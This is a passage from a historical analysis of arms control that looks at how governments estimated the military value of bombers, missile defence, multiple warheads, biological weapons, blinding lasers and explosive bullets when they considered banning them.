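The bomber's reputation as a decisive weapon rested on the belief that civilians under attack would panic and force their government to surrender, since deaths alone would not have been enough. A British committee concluded in 1924 that the effect on morale would be out of all proportion to the physical damage. In 1938 the commissioner of police asked for about 17,000 regular troops to control crowds leaving London, and a group of eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Titmuss went through thousands of official papers and found almost no sign that these fears were based on anything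 but instinct. One of the few pieces of evidence was that as many as 300,000 Londoners had sheltered in underground stations on a single night in 1918, but that may show only sensible caution, not panic.

The planners also underestimated how much damage each ton of bombs would do to houses. For every civilian killed, 35 people lost their homes, temporarily or permanently. The planners had prepared for deaths and hysteria, and the size of the housing problem surprised them.

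### What the fear did at Geneva

The highest forecasts came too late to affect the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932 and had effectively collapsed by June 1934. Ministers there were using an older estimate of fifty casualties per ton of bombs. On 6 June 1932 the home secretary, Sir Herbert Samuel, told a meeting of British and Dominion ministers that in a war with France, London might receive 100 tons of bombs on the first day and suffer 5,000 casualties. Scovill, in *The Royal Air Force, the Middle East, and Disarmament, 1919-1934*, traces the ministers' argument through the Cabinet papers. Samuel's figure was lower than the 1937 forecasts but still too high. London never suffered as many casualties in a day during the Second World War as the Air Staff had forecast in 1924, although Germany claimed to have dropped 1,184 tons on the city in its heaviest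 raid.

Fear of bombing created a real demand for a ban. The proposal before ministers that day was to abolish military and naval aviation altogether and put civil aviation under some form of control. It came from Stanley Baldwin, who often acted as deputy prime minister, and Sir John Simon, the foreign secretary, had drafted it. Samuel supported it without reservation. So did Lord Snowden, who expected that if the government began teaching people how to behave in an air raid, they would immediately demand the abolition of military aircraft. The ministers for the army and the navy were also in favour, partly because it would reduce the danger of a knock-out blow at the start of a war. (Scovill notes that both services had been willing to sacrifice the Royal Air Force before, for reasons of their own.)

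Few of these men thought a ban would survive a long war. Ramsay MacDonald, the prime minister, had said that spring that a ban might still protect London from a full-scale attack in the first hours of a war. This limited claim is reasonable if one fears those hours most.

On 22 June the American delegation presented President Hoover's plan to abolish all bombers and prohibit all aerial bombing. A month later the conference adopted a resolution that went much of the way toward this. According to *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (Madariaga, 1932), the resolution would absolutely forbid attacks on civilians, and the parties would give up all aerial bombing once they had agreed on limits for military aircraft and a way to stop the misuse of civil ones. The conference's air specialists had already failed to agree on which aircraft were offensive.

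The same fear made governments unwilling to disarm first, or on terms that left a neighbour ahead. In April 1932 Lord Londonderry, the air minister, gave his colleagues a comparison with France. If both countries scrapped their bombers, Britain would have 150 other military aircraft and 35 civil ones, against 1,021 and 269 for France. With those, he said, France could still drop 210 tons of bombs a day on London. At fifty casualties per ton, that would mean 10,500 casualties a day. Because ministers expected so much harm from each ton, they had more reason to fear the aircraft that a ban would leave behind. At the rate cities actually suffered in 1940–41, the casualty estimate would have been about a third as high.

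Both effects appear in Baldwin (1932), *The bomber will always get through*. Baldwin told the House of Commons that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from being bombed, and that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours. He wanted to abolish the world's air forces if possible, but he thought fear was much more likely to make people want more armaments than to deter them from war. He also doubted that a desperate country would keep any promise not to bomb. Britain had a comparatively small air force and would not accept cuts that preserved the gap. *World police for world peace* (2009) points out that Baldwin did not propose a larger bomber force as a deterrent either.

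### Airliners and frontier policing

A ban on bombers would not have been enough, because airliners could also carry bombs. Unless governments controlled civil aviation too, a country with a large airline fleet would become a great air power as soon as everyone else disarmed. France proposed to put civil aviation under international ownership and to create an international police force. The proposal may not have been sincere. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* cites the French Foreign Ministry's archives in support of a contemporary's view that the men behind it "did not mean to disarm at all". British air officials feared that France would have too much influence over an international airline system.

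Other countries did not want their aviation controlled. Canada, which used aircraft to cover its huge distances, called the French scheme unfeasible. When Anthony Eden argued for control in February 1933, the American delegate replied that his country's geographical position made it neither feasible nor desirable (*Regulation of Aviation*, Papers Past). Baldwin himself assured the Commons a month later that control must not hamper the growth of aviation (Hansard, 1933). A bombing ban was not safe without foreign supervision of aviation, and few governments were ready to accept that for a growing industry.

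Colonial policing was a narrower obstacle to abolishing bombing. Britain bombed rebellious tribes in Iraq and on the north-west frontier of India because this was cheaper than sending troops and fewer Britons died. The Government of India asked to keep complete freedom of action except against open towns. Britain's draft treaty of March 1933 proposed to abolish all bombing "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions". Papers Past's *To Abolish Bombing* reports that delegates sarcastically asked why remote regions should enjoy this benefit of civilisation when places nearer the capital could not.

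Sir Samuel Hoare, the secretary of state for India, had already pointed out that if Britain kept bombers to police its colonies, France would insist on keeping some in North Africa and could quickly fly them to Europe. An exception for the colonies would therefore have left bombers available for use in Europe, which control of airliners was meant to prevent.

Labour politicians later blamed Londonderry for wrecking the conference over this clause, and one of his own speeches gave the charge some support. In May 1935 he told the House of Lords that amid the public outcry he had had "the utmost difficulty" in preserving the bomber even for the frontiers of India and the Middle East (Hansard, 1935). Scovill's reading of the Cabinet papers is more favourable to him. Many colleagues shared his view, and in November 1933 both he and Simon suggested dropping the police exception. By then Hitler's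 government had left the conference, after a long dispute in which Germany demanded equal rights to arms and France demanded security first. Britain's exception made agreement harder, but removing it earlier would not have settled that dispute, and civil aviation would still have been an obstacle.

The talks delayed Britain's work on new heavy bombers by about two years, although no treaty was ever signed. Britain had proposed that no military aircraft should weigh more than three tons unladen, and its newest heavy bomber weighed nearly twice that. Londonderry told the Lords that his ministry had therefore postponed work on new heavy types until the summer of 1934, and admitted that Britain was now behind.

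British ministers also misjudged who would gain most from a ban on bombing, although this error is harder to prove. They assumed that London had more to lose from bombing than any other capital, and New Zealand's government thought that a ban might benefit the United Kingdom more than any other power. In the Second World War, the Allies dropped more than a million tons of bombs on Germany, many times what Germany dropped on Britain, so a ban that both sides kept would have spared German cities far more than British ones. Nobody could easily have foreseen this in 1932, because Germany had no air force and the enemy in British calculations was France.

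### The American shield in space

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to find ways of shooting down nuclear missiles in flight. Some of the weapons would be in orbit, and none of them existed. Eleven years earlier the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting missile defences, after both realised that an attacker could easily overwhelm such defences with decoys and multiple warheads. *Whatever Happened to Arms Control?* describes the treaty as an easy win for that reason, but the hope of protecting a whole country remained after it was signed.

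Soviet leaders treated SDI as a serious threat. They worried that even a shield too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. They also feared the expense, and that the research would produce weapons that could strike satellites or targets on the ground. About a week before he met Reagan at Reykjavik, Mikhail Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union was already at the limit of its capabilities and would lose another round of the arms race.

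At Reykjavik, on 11 and 12 October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to halve their long-range nuclear forces within five years, and they discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev made the whole deal conditional on limiting SDI to laboratory work for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

Both men had placed a very high value on technology that nobody could yet evaluate, so if the Soviets overestimated it, Reagan did too. In April 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society reported that physicists would need at least another decade of intensive research to judge whether lasers and particle beams could defend against missiles. Much of the work that Reagan had refused to confine to the laboratory would therefore stay there for years anyway, though he also wanted to test simpler interceptors in space.

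Soviet scientists had been giving a lower estimate of the military value of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) since 1983. A committee under the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov argued that the Soviet Union could defeat a space-based defence with decoys, extra warheads and attacks on the satellites, for a small fraction of what the defence would cost. Gorbachev knew this argument and told Reagan at Reykjavik that the Soviet response would be "asymmetrical", but he still made missile cuts conditional on limits to SDI. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, was freed from internal exile in December 1986. In February 1987 he told a forum in Moscow that SDI was a "Maginot line in space", costly and easy to get around, and that missile cuts should therefore not have to wait for an agreement on it.

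On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev separated the question of intermediate-range missiles from SDI, and that December he and Reagan signed a treaty abolishing those missiles. In September 1989 Moscow also stopped making a missile defence agreement a condition for a treaty on long-range weapons, and the two countries signed that treaty in 1991. Both times, Moscow had decided that it could tolerate SDI, which the Americans had not given up.

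The scientists may not have changed Gorbachev's mind, and SDI may have mattered less than the drama at Reykjavik suggests. Gorbachev badly wanted to cut military spending and needed a success after the failed summit, and the US Congress was giving SDI much less money than Reagan asked for. Drawing on a Soviet official's papers, Pavel Podvig argues in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) that the programme complicated the talks and was not decisive in moving them forward. He says the Soviet Union soon found ways to avoid copying the American effort and kept developing missiles that could penetrate a defence.

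The dates give a rough measure of the damage, which was real even on the sceptical view. SDI held up agreement on intermediate-range missiles for less than five months after Reykjavik, and remained a formal condition for cuts in long-range weapons for almost three years. By the time the Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993, the United States had spent about $30 billion and had no interceptors in orbit. The programme's military value had come almost entirely from its effect on Soviet plans. It was worth most as a bargaining chip at Reykjavik, but Reagan declined to give it up.

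### Multiple warheads

Missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) worked as their designers had promised. Each missile carries several warheads on a small platform, which releases them one after another towards different targets. The United States began flight tests in August 1968, partly to be sure of getting through Soviet missile defences. The Soviet Union did not test a comparable system until 1973.

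The best time to ban MIRVs was before the American tests had finished. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. Radar could detect flight tests, and a state could not rely on a system it had never tested, so a test ban would have been fairly easy to check. Once one side had completed its tests, its rival would have to trust its word about how many warheads each missile carried, or send inspectors.

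When talks on limiting strategic weapons opened in November 1969, the United States was ahead in developing missiles with multiple warheads, and the Nixon administration made no determined effort to have them banned. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to ask for a mutual suspension. That month the American delegation offered to ban testing and deployment, but on condition of on-site inspections, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviet delegation proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing. This would have let Soviet engineers catch up, and nobody could have verified the ban on production. Neither side tried hard to reach a compromise. In June the United States deployed its first Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each.

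The 1972 agreements limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers, but did not limit warheads. By then the original argument for MIRVs had lost most of its force, because there would be hardly any defences to penetrate.

The Americans had misjudged the effect of missile size. Soviet land-based missiles were much larger than American ones, which had seemed clumsy when each carried a single warhead, but with MIRVs a larger missile could carry more warheads. The Soviet SS-18, which entered service in the mid-1970s, could lift nearly nine tonnes, compared with about one for the Minuteman III, and carried up to ten warheads. The Soviet Union eventually had 308 of them. Fully loaded, they could deliver 3,080 warheads against 1,054 American silos, or almost three for each.

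MIRVs also made striking first more attractive. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, he uses up two missiles for every one he destroys and ends up weaker. With ten warheads per missile, he can destroy five silos with a single launch. If those silos also hold missiles with several warheads, he destroys even more warheads per launch, and both sides have more reason to fire early in a crisis.

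American officials had enough information to make a better forecast. In 1969 the Pentagon warned that the SS-9, the SS-18's predecessor, was big enough to carry several warheads and threaten American silos, and used this to argue for missile defence. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. In 1983 he proposed that both countries return to single-warhead missiles.

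The reversal was never complete, because the United States kept much of its force on submarines, which SS-18s could not target, and stayed ahead in total warheads for most of the 1970s. Experts also disagreed about how well a Soviet attack on the silos would have worked. But American governments spent a decade worrying that their land-based missiles were vulnerable, mainly because of MIRVs.

Kissinger's defenders, and Kissinger himself in his memoirs, answered the charge that he had missed a chance for a test ban by arguing that the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept one. It was adding missiles quickly in 1970, and a ban would have left it permanently without a technology that the Americans had nearly mastered. Its delegates also never pursued the subject with much interest. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Moscow never received a good offer. The only formal American proposal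 came late in the testing programme and included a demand for inspections that the Soviet side was bound to reject. Proposing a simple test moratorium in early 1969 would have been a fairer way to find out whether Moscow would agree.

Still, better foresight might not have produced a ban. If both sides had understood in 1969 how much the larger Soviet missiles would gain from MIRVs, Kissinger would have had a strong reason to offer a ban, and Soviet planners would have had a strong reason to turn it down.

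## Biological weapons and blinding lasers: bans based on low expected value

Bombers and multiple warheads stayed lawful because at least one powerful government wanted to keep them. Governments did ban biological weapons in 1972 and blinding lasers in 1995, and the usual explanation is that no government wanted either weapon very much. If so, the two bans are poor evidence of what governments would do about a weapon they valued.

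A government that calls a weapon useless may be wrong or may be saying so to influence others, or its treaty partners may privately disagree. American papers on biological weapons, secret for decades, show fairly well what officials believed when they gave the weapons up. There is less evidence on the Soviet Union and on blinding lasers.

### The American review of 1969

The United States began work on biological weapons in 1942, at first for retaliation. In 1944 Winston Churchill asked the Americans for 500,000 germ bombs in case Hitler used such weapons on Britain, but the factory was still preparing to produce them when the war ended. The programme continued after the war out of bureaucratic momentum and fear of a covert attack, according to *Biological warfare*, the arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker's 2000 review in Issues in Science and Technology of a popular history by Ed Regis.

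On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for a review because he expected growing criticism of chemical and biological weapons, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a guide to the declassified papers. American forces were using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and a nerve gas test in Utah the year before had killed about 3,000 sheep. No military discovery prompted the government to reconsider. Henry Kissinger ordered the review for President Nixon in May.

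The president's science advisory committee had recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed this in October. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson sent Kissinger, a former colleague, studies arguing that the weapons carried high risks and were of limited use to the United States. Only the point about limited use is a judgment of low military value, since a weapon may be too risky to own because it is effective.

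The staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, concluded in a top-secret summary for a meeting on 30 October that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Their effects were hard to predict and to confine to a target, and they would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. Retaliation with them would come too late, because the victim would have to notice the attack, deliver a counterattack and then wait for people to fall ill. The staff also saw little use for biological weapons meant to disable people temporarily. These might help in a first strike on an unprepared, unsophisticated enemy who could not escalate, by which the staff meant "third world" forces.

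The staff set out four options.

| Option | The staff's assessment | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a full capability, including lethal weapons | Unacceptable political cost, no military advantage to offset it | Possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Keep only disabling weapons | High political cost, some advantage in wars with "third world" forces | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Research for offence and defence | High political cost, doubtful offensive value | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
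| Research for defence only | Enough to meet the threat, with a very limited programme | Every agency except the Joint Chiefs |

The staff put political damage first in its reasoning on each of the first three options. A weapon had to be valuable enough to justify the embarrassment of owning it, so even one of modest value would have failed.

### The argument at the meeting

Kissinger chaired the meeting. The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), show Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs, defending the full programme almost alone. He said that biological weapons would be highly effective against a civilian population, and that nobody could test defences without offensive weapons to test them on. He also said that after a strict nuclear arms treaty, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological capability and have nothing to match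 it. He suggested using the disabling weapons in an attack on an island, and conceded under questioning that some children and old people would die.

Vincent McRae, of the president's Office of Science and Technology, thought that commanders would hardly ever choose biological weapons, because they took so long to work and affected people so unpredictably. Ronald Spiers, from the State Department, could imagine circumstances in which the United States might use them first, but he thought it would also be using nuclear weapons by then. Kissinger asked why anyone would need germs in that case. Vannoy replied that it would depend on how much destruction one wanted.

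McRae also admitted that the government had little data on effectiveness, even in the island case. Edward Proctor of the Central Intelligence Agency had no information on Soviet plans. He knew of Soviet and Warsaw Pact exercises with chemical weapons but of none with biological ones. That absence was not very informative, because a state planning a clandestine attack would have little need for field exercises. The officials therefore had a good argument that biological weapons were too slow for retaliation, but little evidence about anything else.

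If they turned out to be wrong, the United States could restart the programme, though a treaty would later make that illegal. By Vannoy's own account, the country had no militarily significant quantity of lethal agents, so keeping a full capability would have meant building one. Spiers estimated that a country starting from scratch would need two to three years to get from research to production. Defensive research would continue, and Nixon's eventual order allowed whatever offensive work that research required.

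Nixon announced his decision on 25 November 1969 at Fort Detrick, the centre of the programme. Time's *Defense* reported that he had rejected the generals' argument that the country needed these weapons to match the Soviet Union. Nixon extended the ban to toxins, poisons that living organisms produce, in February 1970.

### Field trials and the public case

Nixon said biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He said they might cause global epidemics and damage the health of future generations. Tucker calls these stated reasons "demonstrably false". Large field trials had shown that the weapons behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of conditions and could threaten the population of a whole city. No weapon in the American stocks used a contagious disease, so none could have started a global epidemic.

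The secret papers make it hard to accuse Nixon of simply inventing his reasons. In a document for officials only, the National Security Council staff had described the weapons as relatively uncontrollable and unreliable. At the October meeting Kissinger asked whether an epidemic in Western Europe might spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy answered that it was possible to prepare the population. According to the council's minutes, he did not give the obvious reply that the American weapons were not contagious. Wampler notes that Kissinger's staff had worried early on about how to get detailed information on the classified programmes. The trial results may never have reached the people drafting policy in a form they could use.

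McRae and Tucker were probably talking about different things, so McRae's remark about the lack of data need not contradict Tucker's account of the trials. Trials on animals can establish that a weapon reaches its target and makes the target ill, but not how soldiers would respond, how long an enemy would keep fighting while the disease incubated, or what the attacker would gain. Someone who had read every trial report could therefore have thought the device excellent and still doubted that it was worth having.

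The value of such a weapon also depends on what other weapons its owner has. Suppose a nuclear arsenal would deter 95 of every 100 attacks, and a biological arsenal alone would deter 60. If the two work independently, a state with both deters 98, because the biological arsenal deters three of the five attacks that the nuclear arsenal does not. This assumption is generous, since an attacker undeterred by nuclear weapons is unlikely to be deterred by a slower weapon. Even so, biological weapons deter only three more attacks for the nuclear power, while a state with no other deterrent gains twenty times as much from them.

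A nuclear power in this position has a reason to want other governments to think biological weapons are useless, whatever its own scientists have found. Tucker finds it plausible that American planners feared hostile countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb." He reads the renunciation as an attempt to send a misleading message that biological arms had little military utility and were not worth the effort.

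The documents offer limited support for this reading. When Kissinger asked at the October meeting whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, everybody agreed that they could. But nobody said that the United States should therefore play down the weapons' value. Kissinger came closest when he said that attention from senior officials tends to raise a programme's priority, and that the low priority of biological weapons was "a form of tacit arms control". He was talking about the American programme, but the same reasoning would apply to a foreign government deciding what to copy.

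Nixon's speech was also an odd way to tell other governments that biological weapons were useless. It described weapons that could set off global epidemics, which might have appealed to a weak government that wanted to frighten a stronger one. If the purpose was to discourage imitation, the argument about delay would have worked better, and it was true.

There is firmer evidence that officials chose their words for political reasons. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a catalogue of the declassified papers, records that Laird told his staff in the summer of 1969 that it was important to stop using the term "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare. The first paragraph of the president's formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), replaced the term with "Chemical Warfare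 Program" and "Biological Research Program". In December Laird wrote of the "potential humanitarian dividends" of keeping the two apart. Tucker suggests that giving up biological weapons may have been meant to deflect criticism of the war in Vietnam while keeping the option to modernise chemical weapons, which the Pentagon thought more important.

That preference is some of the best evidence that officials sincerely expected little military value from biological weapons. They reviewed chemical and biological weapons in the same papers, at a time when the public disliked both. They expected chemical weapons to take effect quickly, and retaliating with them would force the enemy to wear masks too. The United States kept its lethal chemical weapons for retaliation and gave up its biological ones. Public disgust alone does not easily explain that choice, because it applied to nerve gas as well.

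Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, makes the opposing case that chemical and biological weapons offered a buffer between conventional and nuclear war, and that each superpower needed them to deter the other from using them. The argument works well for chemical weapons, and the NSC staff made a version of it themselves. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a commander who wants a step between shells and nuclear missiles needs a weapon that takes effect during the battle.

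The US conclusion that biological weapons had low military value was sincere but also convenient, and it rested on one strong argument and rather poor data. It applied to a rich country with thousands of nuclear warheads, but Nixon presented it to the world as a fact about the weapons themselves.

### The Soviet programme

Nixon's decision opened the way to a treaty. Britain had proposed a convention on biological weapons alone in August 1969, and only the fourth of the NSC staff's options was compatible with it. The Soviet Union at first wanted to ban chemical weapons in the same agreement but accepted a separate treaty in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons.

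The convention had no inspectors. Vannoy had warned in October 1969 that without on-site inspections the United States had "zero capability" of finding out whether another country was producing biological weapons, and Proctor agreed. William Cargo of the State Department replied that verification mattered less if the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway. The low estimate of the weapon's value thus took the place of verification. If the United States would not have used biological weapons, a Soviet violation would not deprive it of a weapon it needed, and anything the treaty achieved elsewhere was a gain.

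The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its programme, much of it under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tucker writes that the programme dated back to 1928 and eventually dwarfed all others in scale and scope. In 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed more than sixty people. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the work had continued after the treaty.

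Soviet leaders may have valued the weapons more than the Americans did, or may have thought the Americans were lying. Wampler collects several reasons for suspicion. A retired head of the American programme had said in 1964 that biological weapons could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe. Defensive research was hard to distinguish from offensive research, as the officials at Kissinger's meeting had found. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in defiance of Nixon's order. The Soviet expansion was already under way, so this disclosure cannot have started it, but it would have confirmed the suspicions of officials in Moscow.

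Either way, Nixon's announcement did not persuade the Soviet Union, its most important audience. Vannoy had been right to warn that the Soviets might end up with a capability the United States could not match.

It is less clear that the programme helped the Soviet Union. Moscow never used the weapons in a major war, and because it kept them secret, its enemies had little reason to change their plans. The weapons would have mattered in such a war, but nobody can say how much. Iraq's smaller programme may have affected its opponents more. Veterans of the 1991 Gulf War reported that the constant threat of an Iraqi biological attack was among the most stressful parts of the campaign.

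Regis calls Nixon's decision naive and "one of the grandest failures in recent political history", because the Soviet Union and others cheated. Tucker considers this much too harsh. He thinks many more states would probably have pursued biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. Tucker's claim is hard to test because nobody can count the programmes that governments never started. To support his own claim, Regis would have to show that the Soviet Union would have done less if the Americans had carried on, but Soviet suspicion of the American programme suggests the opposite.

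Regis and Tucker also disagree about why armies have so seldom used biological weapons. Regis thinks they are poor weapons, because disease works silently and slowly and so gives no display of force that might make an enemy surrender. Tucker replies that an invisible threat may be more demoralising, and that an old revulsion against poison and disease has done much to hold governments back. The long record of restraint is compatible with both views, so it cannot show that the weapons are useless.

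### The campaign against blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and mark targets. A beam strong enough for some of these tasks can damage the eye. The United States had also been working on tactical laser weapons since the early 1970s. In 1986, at an international conference of the Red Cross, Sweden and Switzerland presented a draft resolution against lasers designed to blind. They argued that these weapons caused unnecessary suffering, which the laws of war already prohibited. They also raised the matter at the UN General Assembly.

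Few governments were interested. Sweden tried again at two UN disarmament meetings, in April and June 1988, and failed at both. An American legal memorandum from that year, included in a casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites these failures as evidence that other countries did not support any restriction on lasers as anti-personnel weapons. Most governments had formed no view on the weapon. They did not know about the research and thought blinding lasers were science fiction.

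Between 1989 and 1991, the ICRC held a series of meetings at which experts discussed what lasers could do, their effects on the eye, and how people cope with sudden blindness. It was unusual for the organisation to campaign against a particular weapon. The closest precedent was its 1918 protest against poison gas, which it recalled in a 1994 pamphlet entitled *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?* Many people had seen photographs of gassed soldiers with bandaged eyes, while few could picture an injury from a battlefield laser. Campaigners also pointed out that no state still blinded people as a punishment, although many still executed them.

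Early in 1995 manufacturers advertised two laser weapons, one of them Chinese, that could be used against people's eyes. According to *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an ICRC blog essay on the timing of weapons bans, the advertisements ended "a certain indifference" among governments that had expected the problem to arise in the distant future, if at all.

The Pentagon had resisted every restriction until September 1995, when William Perry, the secretary of defense, announced that his department would prohibit lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, had been lobbying in Washington before the announcement. The department also cancelled an American laser weapon shortly before the negotiations resumed. In October a conference in Vienna adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons.

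The protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The second half closes the gap left by the word "sole" in the gas declaration of 1899. The text is otherwise narrow. It protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses, not an eye behind binoculars or a gunsight. VICE's *How the US Quietly Field Tests Blinding Laser Weapons* reports that states must take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people with other laser systems. However, blindness that results incidentally from a legitimate military use does not break the rule, an exemption the Pentagon had insisted on.

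### Low value, stigma and timing

Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, attributes the ban's success largely to how little states had to give up. They could still use lasers for sighting and other purposes, even if people went blind as a side effect. They could also use dazzlers, which blind people temporarily and which American troops used in Iraq. Because a dazzler often achieves the same military purpose, permanent blindness adds suffering without much advantage. Even Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which presents the laser ban as a model for other weapons, concedes that blinding lasers would not have revolutionised war.

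Low military value alone does not explain why blinding lasers were banned in 1995. They were no more valuable in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland first sought a ban and failed. If anything, they were less valuable then, because they were further from working. By 1995, however, campaigners had linked the lasers to the memory of gas, and someone had begun to sell them.

The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. The stigma and the sales brochures explain why governments considered a ban, and the weapon's low value helps explain why so few of them then fought it. Low value is a weaker explanation for the Pentagon, which had spent two decades on laser weapons and must have seen some use for them, yet changed its mind within a few months. Public pressure played a part. The Chinese weapon may also have altered the American calculation of relative advantage.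 If blinding lasers became cheap and common, they would endanger the eyes of American pilots and gunners, and the United States had other ways of defeating an enemy. This is an inference from the dates, and Perry did not give it as his reason.

Another reason the banned weapon had little military value is that states with valuable lasers helped to define it. A ban on all lasers that can blind people would have covered a large and useful class, including many of the rangefinders that armies already owned. Negotiators excluded every laser that had another purpose, and then every laser that affected only people looking through optical equipment, which left a weapon that hardly anyone needed.

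It is impossible to say with confidence whether the low estimate was correct, because no army has used such a laser in a war. But the forecast was at least fairly simple, since doctors knew what a laser does to a retina and engineers knew roughly how far a beam would carry. As Crootof points out, governments understood precisely which capabilities they were giving up, even though nobody had used the weapon in combat. The ban came early, but it involved much less guesswork than the 1899 vote on gas shells.

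A critic writing in Just Security, a website on law and national security, raises a different objection. The ICRC maintained that a soldier blinded by a laser would never recover and that no device could replace sight. The critic answers that treatments for blindness are improving so quickly that this premise, and the ban, may soon be obsolete. The protocol's drafters partly provided for this by defining permanent blindness as irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision "with no prospect of recovery", so a laser whose effects doctors could reliably reverse would fall outside the prohibition. The objection still has some force against the campaign's rhetoric.

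### How far the laser ban is a precedent

Crootof wrote her article in answer to Human Rights Watch, which wanted states to ban autonomous weapons as they had banned blinding lasers. She compared earlier bans and listed the features that successful ones shared. She then combined her list with a similar one from Watts (2015), *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, whose criteria include a weapon's effectiveness, its novelty and how far armies have already deployed it. According to the combined list, a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, if its effects are familiar, if earlier rules cover something similar, if it is unlikely to disrupt armies or societies, if the ban is clear and narrow, and if others can detect violations. Blinding lasers meet most of these conditions. She thinks weapons that do not, such as submarines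 and crossbows, are a better guide to what happens when states try to ban something important.

Crootof and Watts drew up this list from a small number of cases whose outcomes they already knew, and some of the features are hard to judge in advance. "Ineffective" is the clearest example, since delegates in 1899 would have called gas shells ineffective. The list is still useful for comparing the two bans. Biological weapons, which neither the Americans nor the Soviets had deployed widely in battle, have some of the features but not others.

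| Feature | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Biological weapons, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Some, but not unique | Doubtful for a nuclear power, possibly great against civilians |
| Substitutes | Dazzlers, ordinary weapons | Nuclear and chemical weapons, for states that had them |
| Earlier rules | General rule against unnecessary suffering | Ban on use in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 |
| Already in arsenals | Prototypes and a few models for sale | Yes, in at least two countries |
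| Scope of the ban | Narrow, covering use and transfer | A whole class of weapons, including possession |
| Detecting violations | Blinded soldiers would be hard to hide | Very difficult without inspections |

The last two rows may matter most for compliance. A government that secretly builds biological weapons violates the 1972 convention as soon as it starts, but the violation may go unnoticed for twenty years. The laser protocol does not forbid developing or storing blinding lasers, so a government violates it only by using or selling one, which other people are likely to witness.

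In November 2015 Crootof wrote that no party had ever violated the protocol and that no state had used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict. The United States had joined the protocol in 2009. In 2018 the American government accused China of pointing lasers at aircraft near its base in Djibouti and causing minor eye injuries to two airmen. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard reported that a Chinese ship had temporarily blinded some of its crew with a military-grade laser. China disputed both accounts. Even if the accounts are accurate, neither incident would clearly violate the protocol, which applies to weapons designed to blind people permanently.

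## How often states misjudged, and in which direction

The submarine proved far more valuable than governments expected in 1899, and the bomber did far less harm per ton of bombs than they expected in 1932. Comparing all the cases may show whether governments tend to underestimate or overestimate new weapons. The comparison should also include explosive bullets, expanding bullets, and the use of the environment as a weapon.

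### Bullets and the weather

In 1863 Russian engineers developed a small exploding bullet for use against ammunition wagons. Watts recounts that by 1867 they had modified it to explode in soft tissue as well. Tsar Alexander II called a conference, which produced the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Its parties, eventually nineteen, renounced explosive or inflammable projectiles under 400 grams in wars among themselves. The delegates thought that a bullet exploding inside a man caused more suffering than was needed to disable him, and that an army would therefore lose little by giving it up. This was a fairly safe estimate, since ordinary bullets already disabled men.

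Russia may have expected more from the bullet than it admitted. The jurist Frits Kalshoven wrote in 1973 that he saw no elite or party interest behind the Russian proposal. By 1985 he thought instead that Russia had worried about its own troops' vulnerability to the new bullets.

The delegates who banned explosive projectiles under 400 grams in the 1868 declaration could not consider aircraft or armoured vehicles, because neither existed. Draft rules of 1922–23 allowed explosive projectiles in air warfare, and several states later issued exploding 12.7-millimetre rounds, which weigh much less than 400 grams, for use against lightly armoured vehicles. These states argued that the declaration did not cover ammunition designed for use against equipment. Scharre and Lamberth describe the ban as superseded by technology but adhered to in spirit.

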